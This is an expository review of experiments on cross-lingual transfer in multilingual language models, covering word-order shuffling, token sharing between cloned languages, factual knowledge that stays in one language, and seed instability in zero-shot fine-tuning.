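"Word order" covers at least two things: which words group into phrases, and how those phrases are arranged. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022) separated the two in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*. They changed only the English text, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and tested on natural languages. The two vocabularies had no tokens in common.

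Take "the old man read two papers". One of their changes shuffles the parts of each phrase but keeps the phrase together, which might give "papers two read old the man". The other shuffles all the words freely, which might give "papers old read the two man", so that "old" no longer stands next to "man". They call the grouping of words into phrases "composition". These are the results on inference (the English column comes from the models trained on English and Spanish):

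| English text | English | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.0 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| Phrases kept, order shuffled | 81.9 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 |
| All words shuffled | 70.5 | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 |

Both kinds of shuffle move words about equally far on average, so the amount of disorder cannot explain the difference. A model trained on fully shuffled English can still do inference in English fairly well, presumably from the words alone, but what it learns is almost useless in other languages. Transfer recovers even if only some of the phrases are kept intact. With three quarters of the phrases broken up, accuracy in Spanish was still 74.2.

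More realistic changes had even less effect. Putting English objects before their verbs, as Hindi and Turkish do, changed inference accuracy by less than 1 point in all six target languages. Chai and colleagues argue that Pires and colleagues found a larger effect because they compared different natural source languages.

This seems to contradict Deshpande and colleagues. If one reverses the parts of every phrase in a sentence, the whole sentence comes out reversed, so inversion is one of the possible results of a phrase-preserving shuffle. Yet inverted English in a new script lost 19 points on inference, while the shuffle lost about 2. Three differences in design could account for this:

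- Chai and colleagues fine-tuned on the shuffled English. It has no consistent order, so the model could not learn to rely on one. Deshpande and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary English and tested on the inverted version, which penalises any reliance on English order.
- Chai and colleagues used a deeper model and much more pretraining text. K and colleagues found that depth matters: with the total number of weights held roughly constant, the gap between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24.
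- Chai and colleagues did not test tagging or entity recognition, where changes of order can do the most damage.

The first of these fits an odd result in the table. Shuffling the phrases made the model slightly worse in English but slightly better in Hindi, whose order differs from English. Chai and colleagues suggest that a model uses every feature that helps with the English task, and that without a fixed phrase order it has to rely on features that Hindi shares. The gain is only 0.7 points, so it is weak evidence that the model otherwise overfits to English.

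Their claim that phrase order matters little holds better for inference than for their other test, which asks the model to find a sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates. On that test, the phrase-preserving shuffle reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 49.4% in Russian and from 82.2% to 68.3% in Spanish.

K and colleagues also shuffled words, and found that entity recognition suffered most. With the heaviest shuffling, Hindi scores fell from 62.9 to 2.9 for entity recognition and from 59.6 to 43.1 for inference. But they shuffled the text only in pretraining and then fine-tuned on text in normal order, so some of the drop may come from the model being given ordered sentences for the first time.

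### Relearning with labelled data

Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Oolong*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models easily overcome changes in word order but not changes in vocabulary. They took models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on a standard set of nine language tasks whose English had been altered. Because the models had labelled examples in the altered language, the experiment measures how well they relearn rather than zero-shot transfer.

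On inference, the encoder RoBERTa scored 88 per cent with ordinary English, 86 with Japanese word order, 85 with the words reversed and 82 with the words in random order. When the researchers replaced its token embeddings with random values, it scored 53, and further pretraining on 15 million tokens raised this to 73. Word order had a large effect only when the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, where Japanese order alone cut the score from 0.58 to 0.21.

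The two sets of results are compatible. A few thousand labelled examples are enough to teach a model that the verb now comes last, because the same rule applies to every sentence, but not to teach it the meanings of tens of thousands of new tokens. In zero-shot transfer the model has no such examples, so it cannot correct even an easy mistake about word order. If some target-language data can be labelled, Wu and colleagues give good reason to worry about vocabulary first.

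### Does alignment cause transfer?

Several of these findings suggest that transfer depends on how well the model matches words across languages. Deshpande and colleagues measured this match directly. In a new-script language, every token has exactly one counterpart in the original. The alignment score is the percentage of tokens whose nearest neighbour among the other language's embeddings is that counterpart. They computed it for six versions of English:

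| English in a new script, with | Alignment (%) | Loss on inference | Loss on entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentences | 90.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| French syntax | 57.3 | 5.7 | 14.2 |
| Different sentences, same domain | 43.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Different sentences, different domain | 11.8 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Inversion | 0.16 | 19.2 | 51.5 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 27.7 | 46.3 |

The rank correlation between alignment and transfer is 0.94 on inference, 0.93 on entity recognition and 0.89 on tagging. These figures rest on only six data points, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. For example, French syntax and text from a different domain reduce transfer by almost the same amount, although alignment is 57 per cent in one case and 12 per cent in the other.

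The correlation also does not show that better alignment would improve transfer. The experiments varied word order or the text, not alignment itself, and these changes could have lowered alignment and harmed transfer in separate ways. For instance, a model that has learned English word order would misread an inverted sentence even if all its embeddings were correctly aligned.

Experiments that intervene more directly give mixed results. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that training encoders to align their representations makes the representations more similar but does not reliably improve task performance. In the false-friends experiment, when English and Turkish shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, the model represented those tokens as more alike than tokens whose meanings matched. Although its alignment was in this sense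 backwards, its accuracy in Turkish was 52.3, compared with 37.8 without shared tokens.

*Can you map it to English?* (2025) tested large language models on items they had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Replacing a model's internal representation of the foreign text with its representation of the English equivalent corrected more answers than replacing it with a control, mainly when the replacement was made in certain middle layers. This is good causal evidence that some failures arise in the representation of the input. But a representation of a whole English sentence contains much more information than a list of word matches, so the finding does not imply that aligning the embeddings of individual tokens would be enough.

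### Does a grammatical rule carry over?

These experiments all measure performance on tasks. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can use evidence about grammar in one language to choose between two rules in another. In "the dogs near the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, *dogs*, not with the nearest noun, *donkey*. A model that has seen only sentences like "the dogs play" can't tell which rule is right, because *dogs* is both the subject and the nearest noun.

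The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on a first language (English, German, Russian or Japanese) and then on English text from which they had removed the sentences that decide the matter. For half of the models, the first-language text did include such sentences. They then gave the models pairs of English sentences and counted how often each model preferred the grammatical one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and models without the decisive sentences scored between 51 and 56. The table shows how many points the decisive sentences added, depending on how many tokens the two stages of training shared:

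| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Only a little of the grammar carries over. Even with English as the first language, accuracy reached only about 61 per cent. Gains were statistically reliable for English and German whenever there were shared tokens, for Russian only with 1,000 shared tokens, and never for Japanese. This ranking can't be attributed to distance from English alone, because Japanese has very few sentences of the decisive kind and so gives the model less to learn from.

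In the most telling case, a model learned English and then a cloned language, an exact copy of English in separate tokens. The grammar was identical, but the model gained almost nothing from its earlier training. Sharing 1,000 tokens between the two languages was enough to restore the whole effect, although it took longer to appear.

There are two reasons for caution. On a second test, which used only 130 sentence pairs from natural text, the gain was reliable only for English. Also, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze all the layers above the embeddings during the second stage, to ensure that any knowledge of the rule came from the first stage. Developers normally let the whole model adapt, or train it on all its languages at once, and either approach might give the model other ways to connect the languages.

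## Why does a fact learned in one language often stay in that language?

A model can determine whether one sentence contradicts another from the two sentences alone, but it cannot determine where a person named Eleni was born unless its training text included the answer. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) similarly distinguishes linguistic ability and reasoning, which build on generalisation, from factual knowledge, which depends on whether the particular fact was in the training data. If all the texts about Eleni are in Greek, a model can answer a Spanish question about her only if it has stored the fact in a form that a Spanish question can also retrieve.

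Many models fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13 per cent lower accuracy when the source and target languages use different scripts, and no significant gap when they share one. Outsiders can seldom inspect such models' training data, so the clearest evidence about the cause comes from experiments in which researchers invented facts or deleted real ones to control what each model could learn in each language.

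### When the language of a text predicts its content

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) with about 2 million parameters. The training data, written in two artificial languages, gave the cities and years in which thousands of invented people were born and died. Each language was a set of sentence templates, mostly five per kind of fact. The two sets of templates shared no words, but names, cities and years were written the same way in both languages.

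Between 0 and 30 per cent of the facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers tested each one-language fact with a held-out template in the same language and with the other language's templates. Accuracy within a language was above 99 per cent in every model, but accuracy across languages ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

Blum and colleagues explain this range by two properties of the data. A text's language is *informative* if it helps predict the content, and *extractable* if it is easy to detect. They argue that when it is both, the model learns early to represent the two languages separately, and facts then fail to transfer between them.

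Suppose that the training data contain these sentences about births:

| | Greek sentences | Spanish sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Athens | 90 | 10 |
| Born in Madrid | 10 | 90 |

Before the model has learned anything about individual people, the best it can do without using the language is to give each city a probability of one half. The training loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct city, is then 1 bit per sentence. If the model detects the language, it can give Athens 90 per cent in Greek and 10 per cent in Spanish, which lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits. Language is therefore a shortcut that roughly halves the loss before the model learns any facts about people. If what the model then learns about Eleni builds on a strong distinction between Greek and Spanish, a Spanish question about her puts it in a different internal state from the Greek sentences that contained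 the answer.

Language stops being a useful shortcut once the model has learned each person's city, but Blum and colleagues found that the model's representations still distinguish between the languages after that. In natural language inference, by contrast, the model keeps using the negation cue to choose its answers.

One experiment varied informativeness, meaning how well a sentence's language predicts the fact, by adding sentences about new people. In the example, adding 80 Spanish sentences about people born in Athens and 80 Greek sentences about people born in Madrid would make the language useless for predicting the city. This gives the *balanced* dataset. The *imbalanced* dataset instead adds the 160 sentences to the larger groups, Spanish sentences about Madrid and Greek sentences about Athens. The language would then be more useful, and predicting the city from it would have a loss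 of 0.31 bits. Models trained on imbalanced data consistently had the worst recall across languages. Balancing improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages.

One experiment tested the effect of extractability, or how easily the model can tell which language a text is in. It varied the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. With a word tokeniser, almost every token reveals the language. With a character tokeniser and lower-case text, the model has to combine many characters to tell. A third version kept the character tokeniser but put one language's templates in capitals, which makes the language easy to detect again without changing the facts or wording. For any given share of facts in both languages, the models with a character tokeniser and all-lower-case text did best. More templates per language also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much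 training did not.

The researchers measured how far a model had merged its languages with a *language unification score*:

Unification = E[ sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X) ]

X is the set of internal vectors for sentences that state a fact in one language, and Y is the set for sentences that state the same fact in another language. sim is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, and E is the average over facts. If two Spanish wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.8, and a Spanish and a Greek wording have a similarity of 0.4, the score for that fact is 0.5.

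Across training runs, the score correlates with recall across languages at 0.97. A version based on gradients (the changes to the weights that each example would produce) reaches 0.94. The share of facts stated in both languages also correlates strongly with recall, so these correlations alone do not show that merged representations cause recall across languages. The experiments with balanced data and capital letters are better causal evidence, because they changed one property of the data and recall changed with it. A high score early in training can be misleading, because an untrained model has not yet learned to tell the languages apart and so scores about 1.

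The artificial languages have almost no grammar, and real languages rarely spell every name the same way. Still, results from real models offer some support. In four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, a language's vocabulary overlap with English correlated with the consistency of factual answers at 0.69 on average. When the source language was Japanese or Chinese, overlap explained almost none of the variation.

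### The value of a sentence in another language

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted them into ordinary pretraining text. For each fact in each language, they generated 200 to 300 short documents in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They transliterated the names so that English and Arabic documents about Cultramive would not share the tokens of its name.

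They then pretrained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and another language. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the design covered all 16 combinations. Multiple-choice questions in both languages measured what the model had learned. For questions in language A, the researchers fitted the line

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, α is the accuracy without any exposure, and ε is the error. Their score is

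100 × β_B / β_A,

the value of an exposure in the foreign language as a percentage of the value of a native one, averaged over both directions. In one English–Arabic model, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy on English questions by 49 points, and 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The score in that direction is therefore 0.6 per cent.

| Languages | Parameters | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
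| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5 |
| Two copies of English, same text in both | 360 million | −0.1 |

The score is noisy. The 0.9 has a 95 per cent interval of −5.5 to 7.4, and each row comes from a single training run. Gaber and colleagues read the small negative values as zero and warn against interpreting differences of a few points, which would include the apparent gain from scale.

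Training on Arabic slightly improved the bilingual model's predictions of English text, even though hardly any facts carried over from Arabic to English. Its perplexity on English was 19.5, compared with 20.5 for a model trained on the English half of the data alone (lower is better).

### Two copies of the same language

Facts stay apart even between cloned copies of English that differ only in their tokens, so separate tokens are enough to cause this. Grammar, culture and data quality, which might otherwise explain the English–Arabic result, are the same in every copy.

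This result may be compatible with Blum and colleagues' account, because the two experiments differ in how well the language of a passage predicts the next token. By their account, cloning a language should favour sharing, since the copies contain the same kind of text in equal amounts and the language of a passage gives no clue to its subject. But the answer in their experiment was a token that both languages used, whereas every token in a cloned language belongs to one half of the vocabulary, so a model that detects the language can rule out the other half. Neither experiment directly tests whether this difference explains the results.

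The embeddings show that the model learned much the same structure for both copies, but in different parts of the embedding space. Matching tokens in the two copies had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01. Fitting a single linear map from one copy's embeddings to the other's raised the similarity to 0.56 for tokens not used to fit the map.

Gaber and colleagues then forced the copies to share part of each embedding. If an embedding has 960 numbers, tying 20 per cent of them gives *dog* the same 192 numbers in both copies.

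| Share of each embedding tied (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 82.7 |
| 90 | 95.8 |
| 99 | 99.1 |

The jump between 20 and 50 per cent suggests a threshold. Sharing a few tokens completely worked better than sharing every token partially. When the copies shared only the most frequent 2 per cent of tokens, which make up half of running text, the score was 59.9. When they shared 8 per cent of the vocabulary, the score was 66.9 if the shared tokens covered 69 per cent of the text and 51.7 if they covered 47 per cent. These results agree with Yamaguchi and colleagues' grammar experiment, in which sharing 1,000 tokens restored the transfer of an agreement rule between clones.

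In another run, matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could change separately during training. The score was 78.6, or 84.6 when both copies had the same text. Gaber and colleagues conclude that pretraining drives aligned tokens apart. The tokens did separate, but only slightly, with matching tokens having an average similarity of 0.94 at the end.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, ran a similar test and found that a model with copied starting embeddings learned as efficiently as a model with only one language. However, they measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, which may be less sensitive to a small mismatch than recall of a rare fact. They also took a model trained on one language, duplicated its embeddings to make up to eight copies, and trained it further. It recovered its earlier performance in no more than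 2 per cent of the original number of training steps. A network of this design can therefore use one set of knowledge for several copies, but ordinary training from random starting values does not produce that solution.

### Attempts to connect the languages

One standard way to encourage a model to link its languages is code-switching, which replaces random words in the training text with their translations. Gaber and colleagues tried this on English and Arabic, mixing up to 60 per cent of documents and replacing up to half of the words. They left the documents about the invented facts unmixed, as a developer would have to do with most text. The best score was 2.2 per cent, no better than noise. The same method scored 71.8 per cent between two copies of English. Code-switching can therefore connect two sets of tokens, but it needs something that the two copies share and English and Arabic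 don't, perhaps the same grammar or an exact counterpart for every word.

Activation alignment adds a loss term that rewards similar internal vectors for passages with the same meaning. Its best score for English and Arabic was 2.5. The method may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had only whole translated documents and paired passages by their relative position.

Howe and Wingate's experiments suggest that poor pairing is not the only obstacle. With two copies of English, whose texts they could pair perfectly, an alignment term brought no measurable improvement. Adding texts followed by their exact "translation" into the other copy brought none either, although the model learned to translate almost without error. With six or eight copies, the alignment term removed over 80 per cent of the disadvantage of having separate vocabularies. Howe and Wingate offer no definite explanation.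 One possibility is that separate storage becomes too demanding as the number of copies grows.

Gaber and colleagues had more success when they removed the separate tokens. They call their method word-wise translation. A program replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "the small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". If two Arabic words translate as *dog*, one becomes *dog1*, so the program can turn the model's output back into Arabic. The program spells out words missing from the dictionary, about 0.3 per cent of running text, in Latin letters.

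At 360 million parameters, this raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent (the interval for the difference is 7.5 to 16.1 points). At 7 billion, the score rose from 5.9 to 12.5 per cent, and the English–Russian score rose from 1.9 to 23.3. English perplexity also improved. However, the converted Arabic needs 30 per cent more tokens.

The meaning of the shared tokens was essential. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, the score fell to 3.0. When they only spelled Arabic in Latin letters, the score was −0.3. Kallini and colleagues had found that even false friends helped a model do inference in another language, but for facts, shared tokens with the wrong meanings seem to help little or not at all.

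These results only partly support the paper's description of separate tokens as the "fundamental barrier". Merging the tokens raises transfer between two copies of English from zero to 100 per cent, but between English and Arabic only to 12.6 per cent. Imperfect dictionary matches account for some of the large loss that remains between natural languages, and differences in grammar probably account for more. Tying only half of each embedding also works much less well for the converted Arabic, which scored 1.7 per cent, against 82.7 per cent for the copies of English.

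The percentages depend on fitting a straight line, although accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. A curve with this shape fits the data better and gives far lower values of 0.15 per cent for English and Arabic and 0.49 per cent with word-wise translation. At 0.49 per cent, 1,000 foreign exposures are worth about five native ones, even after the tokens have been merged. Gaber and colleagues prefer the line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its estimate of a foreign exposure's value unreliable. The main comparisons come out in the same order with either method of fitting, so the ranking of methods is much more reliable than the figure of 12.6.

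### Unequal amounts of text

All these models were trained on equal amounts of each language, whereas commercial models are usually trained on far more English. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) varied the proportions, whereas Blum and colleagues varied the content. Schäfer and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million parameters on two copies of English.

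When the two copies had equal amounts of text, training on one did not improve the model's predictions in the other. The model predicted text slightly worse than one trained on half the data in a single language. When one copy made up 90 per cent of the text, the model predicted the rarer copy as well as a single-language model trained on about twice as much text as that copy contained. The similarity between matching embeddings also rose from 0.02 to 0.28. A dominant language seems to give the model a structure that it can reuse for the rarer one, and the benefit grew with longer training and larger models.

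There is only weak evidence that the dominance of English in real training data has the same effect. With English and French in the same proportions and no shared tokens, French gained only 5 per cent in data efficiency. Allowing the languages to share tokens raised this to 27 per cent, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that the imbalance brought French and English representations closer together, and they call the result for real languages inconclusive. They also measured how well the models predicted text in general, not how well they recalled facts.

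### Removing facts from the second language

Researchers can count exactly how often an invented fact appears in training, but these facts appear at most about a thousand times per language, far less often than famous people appear in English text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether real facts learned in English transfer to Persian. They took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing sentences related to 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The model then had to choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, such as other cities in the same region.

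| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, for facts correct in English (%) | Correct in Persian, for facts wrong in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Everything | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence that names Einstein | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Without a similar number of unrelated sentences | 61.6 | 30.1 |

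A model trained on all the English and Persian text appears to transfer 60 per cent of its English facts to Persian. Removing every sentence about the people and places tested from the Persian text lowers this to 40 per cent. Removing unrelated sentences has no such effect, so the drop comes from losing the facts rather than from having less text. Much of what looks like transfer in an ordinary test is therefore knowledge the model learned in the target language.

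Even the 40 per cent overstates transfer, since a model with no Persian training scores 27.5 per cent through chance and superficial cues. Comparing the two columns gives better evidence. The English-only model does 3.4 points better on facts that it gets right in English, which may only mean that those facts are easier. After training on Persian text that leaves out the subjects, the difference is 15.5 points, so some knowledge did transfer. When the wrong answers are drawn at random instead of chosen to be plausible, the 39.9 per cent rises to 49.9, because the model can often rule out a Japanese city for someone with a Persian name without knowing anything about the person.

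Transfer depended strongly on how often the subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at little better than chance, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46 to 51 per cent. Facts about Persian subjects, which had a median of 284 English mentions, transferred at 25.0 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for other facts. This pattern fits reasonably well with Gaber and colleagues' results. If each English exposure improves recall in the other language only slightly, a few hundred will have no visible effect but a million may. The pattern also means that transfer from English helps least with local knowledge, which English text seldom covers.

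Training on a subject's name in Persian was not enough to connect it to the English facts. When Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the subject's name but no facts, the score fell to 35.6. They suggest that these repetitive sentences may have created a shallow representation specific to Persian, or harmed the model as duplicated text often does.

### Why did tasks cross over when facts did not?

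These findings appear to conflict with those of Deshpande and colleagues, who also tested transfer to a cloned language. When the clone differed from the original only in script, their encoders lost only about a point on natural language inference. Four differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

A skill such as inference may transfer between languages even when a fact does not. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that Hu and co-workers (2024) tested the two separately in large models. Reasoning that required no factual knowledge transferred almost perfectly, but retrieval of facts did not. A model can also learn linguistic skills separately in each language with few parameters. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites evidence that models with 100 million parameters match far larger ones on such skills. A model can learn grammar from nearly every sentence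 in a language, but only a few sentences mention a particular subject such as Cultramive.

This can't be the whole answer, because skills have also failed to transfer between separate vocabularies. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on language tasks in one copy of English and tested them in the other. The models did badly when the two copies had equal amounts of pretraining text. Inference also transferred poorly in Kallini and colleagues' models without shared tokens.

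Deshpande and colleagues' main experiment used the same sentences for both versions of a language, which could help a model match them. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) shows that this can matter a great deal. Dufter and Schütze trained small encoders on the New Testament in English and in a clone, and scored how well the model matched words and sentences with their counterparts. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when each version had a different half of the book, although halving the text also made the models worse in general. But identical text was not enough for Gaber and colleagues' copies of English, which still scored −0.1. Deshpande and colleagues' encoders did not depend on it either, since their scores fell by only a few points when the two versions used different Wikipedia articles.

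A small model might have to share representations between languages because it has no room to store everything twice. Consistent with this, a much larger encoder lowered Dufter and Schütze's score from 0.70 to 0.58. But among models that predict the next word, separation between two copies appears at every size from about 1 million to 7 billion parameters. Howe and Wingate trained their models on so much text that capacity was scarce, and the models still stored duplicates. Size may change the degree of sharing, but it doesn't distinguish the experiments that found transfer from those that did not.

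The difference in training objective fits the results best. The models that transferred well between clones were encoders trained to predict hidden tokens, while those that kept the clones apart were trained to predict the next token. An encoder sees context on both sides of a gap, and its training may also connect vocabularies by accident. The special token that marks a gap is the same in every language, and the procedure replaces some words with random ones from the whole vocabulary, which puts words from one language into sentences of the other. Dufter and Schütze found that removing either of these links alone barely changed the score (0.66 and 0.68, against 0.70). Giving each language separate position embeddings lowered it to 0.30, and removing all three links lowered it to 0.12.

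Next-word training has no gap token and no random replacement. Code-switching, which restores some of the mixing they provide, also raised the score between two copies of English to 71.8. The training objective is therefore a plausible cause, but none of these experiments compares otherwise identical models trained on the same text with each objective, and none inserts counted facts into an encoder. An encoder with excellent transfer on inference might still keep its facts in one language.

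## Why can accuracy in the training language not show which model will transfer?

Suppose that a model has to give each sentence one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, and can use two cues. Cue A depends on a word's position and cue B on its meaning. In the source language, both cues always equal y. The model combines them into a score,

aA + (1 − a)B,

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

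In the source language, the score is ay + (1 − a)y = y, which is right for every value of a. In the target language, cue B still equals y but cue A reverses, so A = −y. The score becomes

−ay + (1 − a)y = y(1 − 2a),

which is right only if a is below one half. A model with a = 0.4 and a model with a = 0.6 both label every source-language sentence correctly. In the target language, the model with a = 0.4 is always right and the model with a = 0.6 is always wrong. If cue A reverses in only 30 per cent of target sentences, the model with a = 0.6 scores 70 per cent.

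Training on the source language cannot determine *a*, because the loss is the same for every value of *a*. Training changes a weight only if the change lowers the loss, so *a* stays near its random starting value. Adding source-language data to the training or development set would not help, because the two cues agree in that data too. Researchers call this under-specification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data equally well but differ on other data.

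Real cues have exceptions, as the adjective rule does in English. Suppose cue A is wrong in one source-language sentence in 1,000. The model with a = 0.6 then scores 99.9 per cent in the source language instead of 100. On XNLI's English development set of 2,490 items, the difference would be two or three answers.

### Ten runs of the same experiment

*Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares the results that four research groups published for the same test. All four had fine-tuned mBERT on English documents from MLDoc, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The models' accuracy was between 93.2 and 94.2 per cent in English but ranged from 56.5 to 73.2 per cent in Japanese.

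To find out how much of this was chance, the researchers fine-tuned mBERT ten times on MLDoc and ten times on XNLI. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added classifier and the order of the training examples. In each run they kept the checkpoint with the best score on the English development set. The ten English scores on each task were within 0.9 points of each other, but the scores in other languages varied much more.

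They also tested whether English accuracy can be used to tell when a model is improving in another language. They took pairs of checkpoints whose target-language test accuracy differed by at least half a point, and counted how often accuracy on a development set had changed in the same direction. Random guessing would predict the direction correctly 50 per cent of the time.

| Task and target language | Lowest of ten runs (%) | Highest of ten runs (%) | English development set agrees (%) | Target development set agrees (%) |
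|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, Spanish | 77.7 | 82.3 | 59 | 92 |
| Topics, French | 63.4 | 78.4 | 57 | 97 |
| Topics, Japanese | 60.6 | 67.7 | 42 | 98 |
| Topics, Chinese | 62.6 | 70.2 | 50 | 95 |
| Inference, French | 72.9 | 74.6 | 88 | 87 |
| Inference, Thai | 51.0 | 55.3 | 56 | 93 |
| Inference, Turkish | 60.3 | 61.9 | 35 | 85 |

The problem is worse for topic classification than for inference. Accuracy in French varies by 15 points on topic classification and by less than 2 on inference, so the language alone does not determine how unstable transfer is. Keung and colleagues attribute the better agreement on XNLI, the inference dataset, to its translated test sets. The stories in MLDoc, the topic dataset, differ from language to language, so some of the instability on that task may come from the content.

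This makes small improvements hard to trust. On test sets of this size, a difference of 2.5 points would pass the usual significance test, yet the ten runs differ by more than that in every MLDoc language and in about half of the XNLI languages. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one because of a lucky seed. Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?*, found that this had probably happened with two earlier techniques for aligning languages, which no longer consistently beat mBERT without alignment when each method was run with five seeds. The seeds hardly affected English. For entity recognition, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points in English, 2.5 in Spanish and 2.9 in Arabic.

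Much larger models can be unstable too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is a 2026 study of a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Greek. Its accuracy varied more between three seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. The researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down, and they estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition. Since the model was trained for Greek, a lack of target-language training can't be the only source of such variation.

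English accuracy is still useful for comparing models that differ greatly in ability. Across twenty language models, *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found a linear relation between accuracy in the source and target languages. The ten mBERT runs are almost equally accurate in English, so this relation gives no way to choose between them.

### Forgetting

Under-specification explains why English accuracy might be uninformative about transfer, but in Japanese and Turkish, accuracy goes down more often than not when English accuracy goes up. To reproduce this in the toy example, *a* would have to drift upwards during training, and the source-language loss does not push it either way.

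Keung and colleagues suggest that the drift is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. During pretraining, mBERT learned to represent many languages in compatible ways. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to suit English sentences, which can damage that compatibility without affecting English scores. In one run, English and Spanish accuracy rose together while Japanese accuracy fell.

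In *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022) doubt that forgetting is a sufficient explanation. They cite experiments in which preserving a model's ability to fill in missing words in many languages during fine-tuning improved transfer but left a gap. They also argue that other common explanations of unstable fine-tuning, such as small datasets or a faulty version of the training algorithm, do not explain why scores vary so much more in the target language than in the source. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that many of these explanations are disputed, and that some researchers propose under-specification instead, especially for data unlike the training set.

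The two accounts are compatible. Forgetting is one way the weights can change during fine-tuning, and under-specification explains why English data do not prevent it.

### A path between two models

Wu and colleagues looked for under-specification in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned one copy of an encoder on source-language task data and another on source- and target-language data together. Both copies started from the same weights, so the bilingual model shows what training would have found if target-language labels had been available. They then mixed the two models according to

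θ(α) = αθ_bilingual + (1 − α)θ_source,

where θ is the full list of a model's weights. At α = 0 the mixture is the source-only model, at α = 1 it is the bilingual model, and at α = 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two.

The experiment tested mBERT and the large version of XLM-R on four tasks: inference, entity recognition, tagging and parsing. The source language was English or Arabic. The eight target languages were Arabic (only when the source was English), Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. For each mixture, the researchers measured performance in both languages as a share of the bilingual model's performance.

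Performance in the source language stayed almost constant along the path. Performance in the target language started low and rose smoothly in a nearly straight line, apart from slight dips for mBERT near α = 0.1 and α = 0.9.

A source-only model probably does badly in the target language because source-language data do not move training towards weights that suit both languages. Such weights exist, since the bilingual model has the same architecture and does well in both. The model could also reach them without first becoming worse at the source language, at least along the path that the researchers tested, where the source-language score stayed constant.

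Moving along the path is like lowering *a* from 0.6 to 0.4 in the toy example, where target-language accuracy jumps as *a* passes 0.5. A real test set has thousands of items that depend on position and meaning to different degrees, so the answers should change a few at a time, which fits the smooth rise.

The shape of the performance surface also explains the effect of random seeds. Around the weights that source-only training finds, source-language performance is flat but target-language performance slopes, so a small random change to the weights alters the target score but not the source score. The slope is gentler for XLM-R than for mBERT, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be why XLM-R transfers better.

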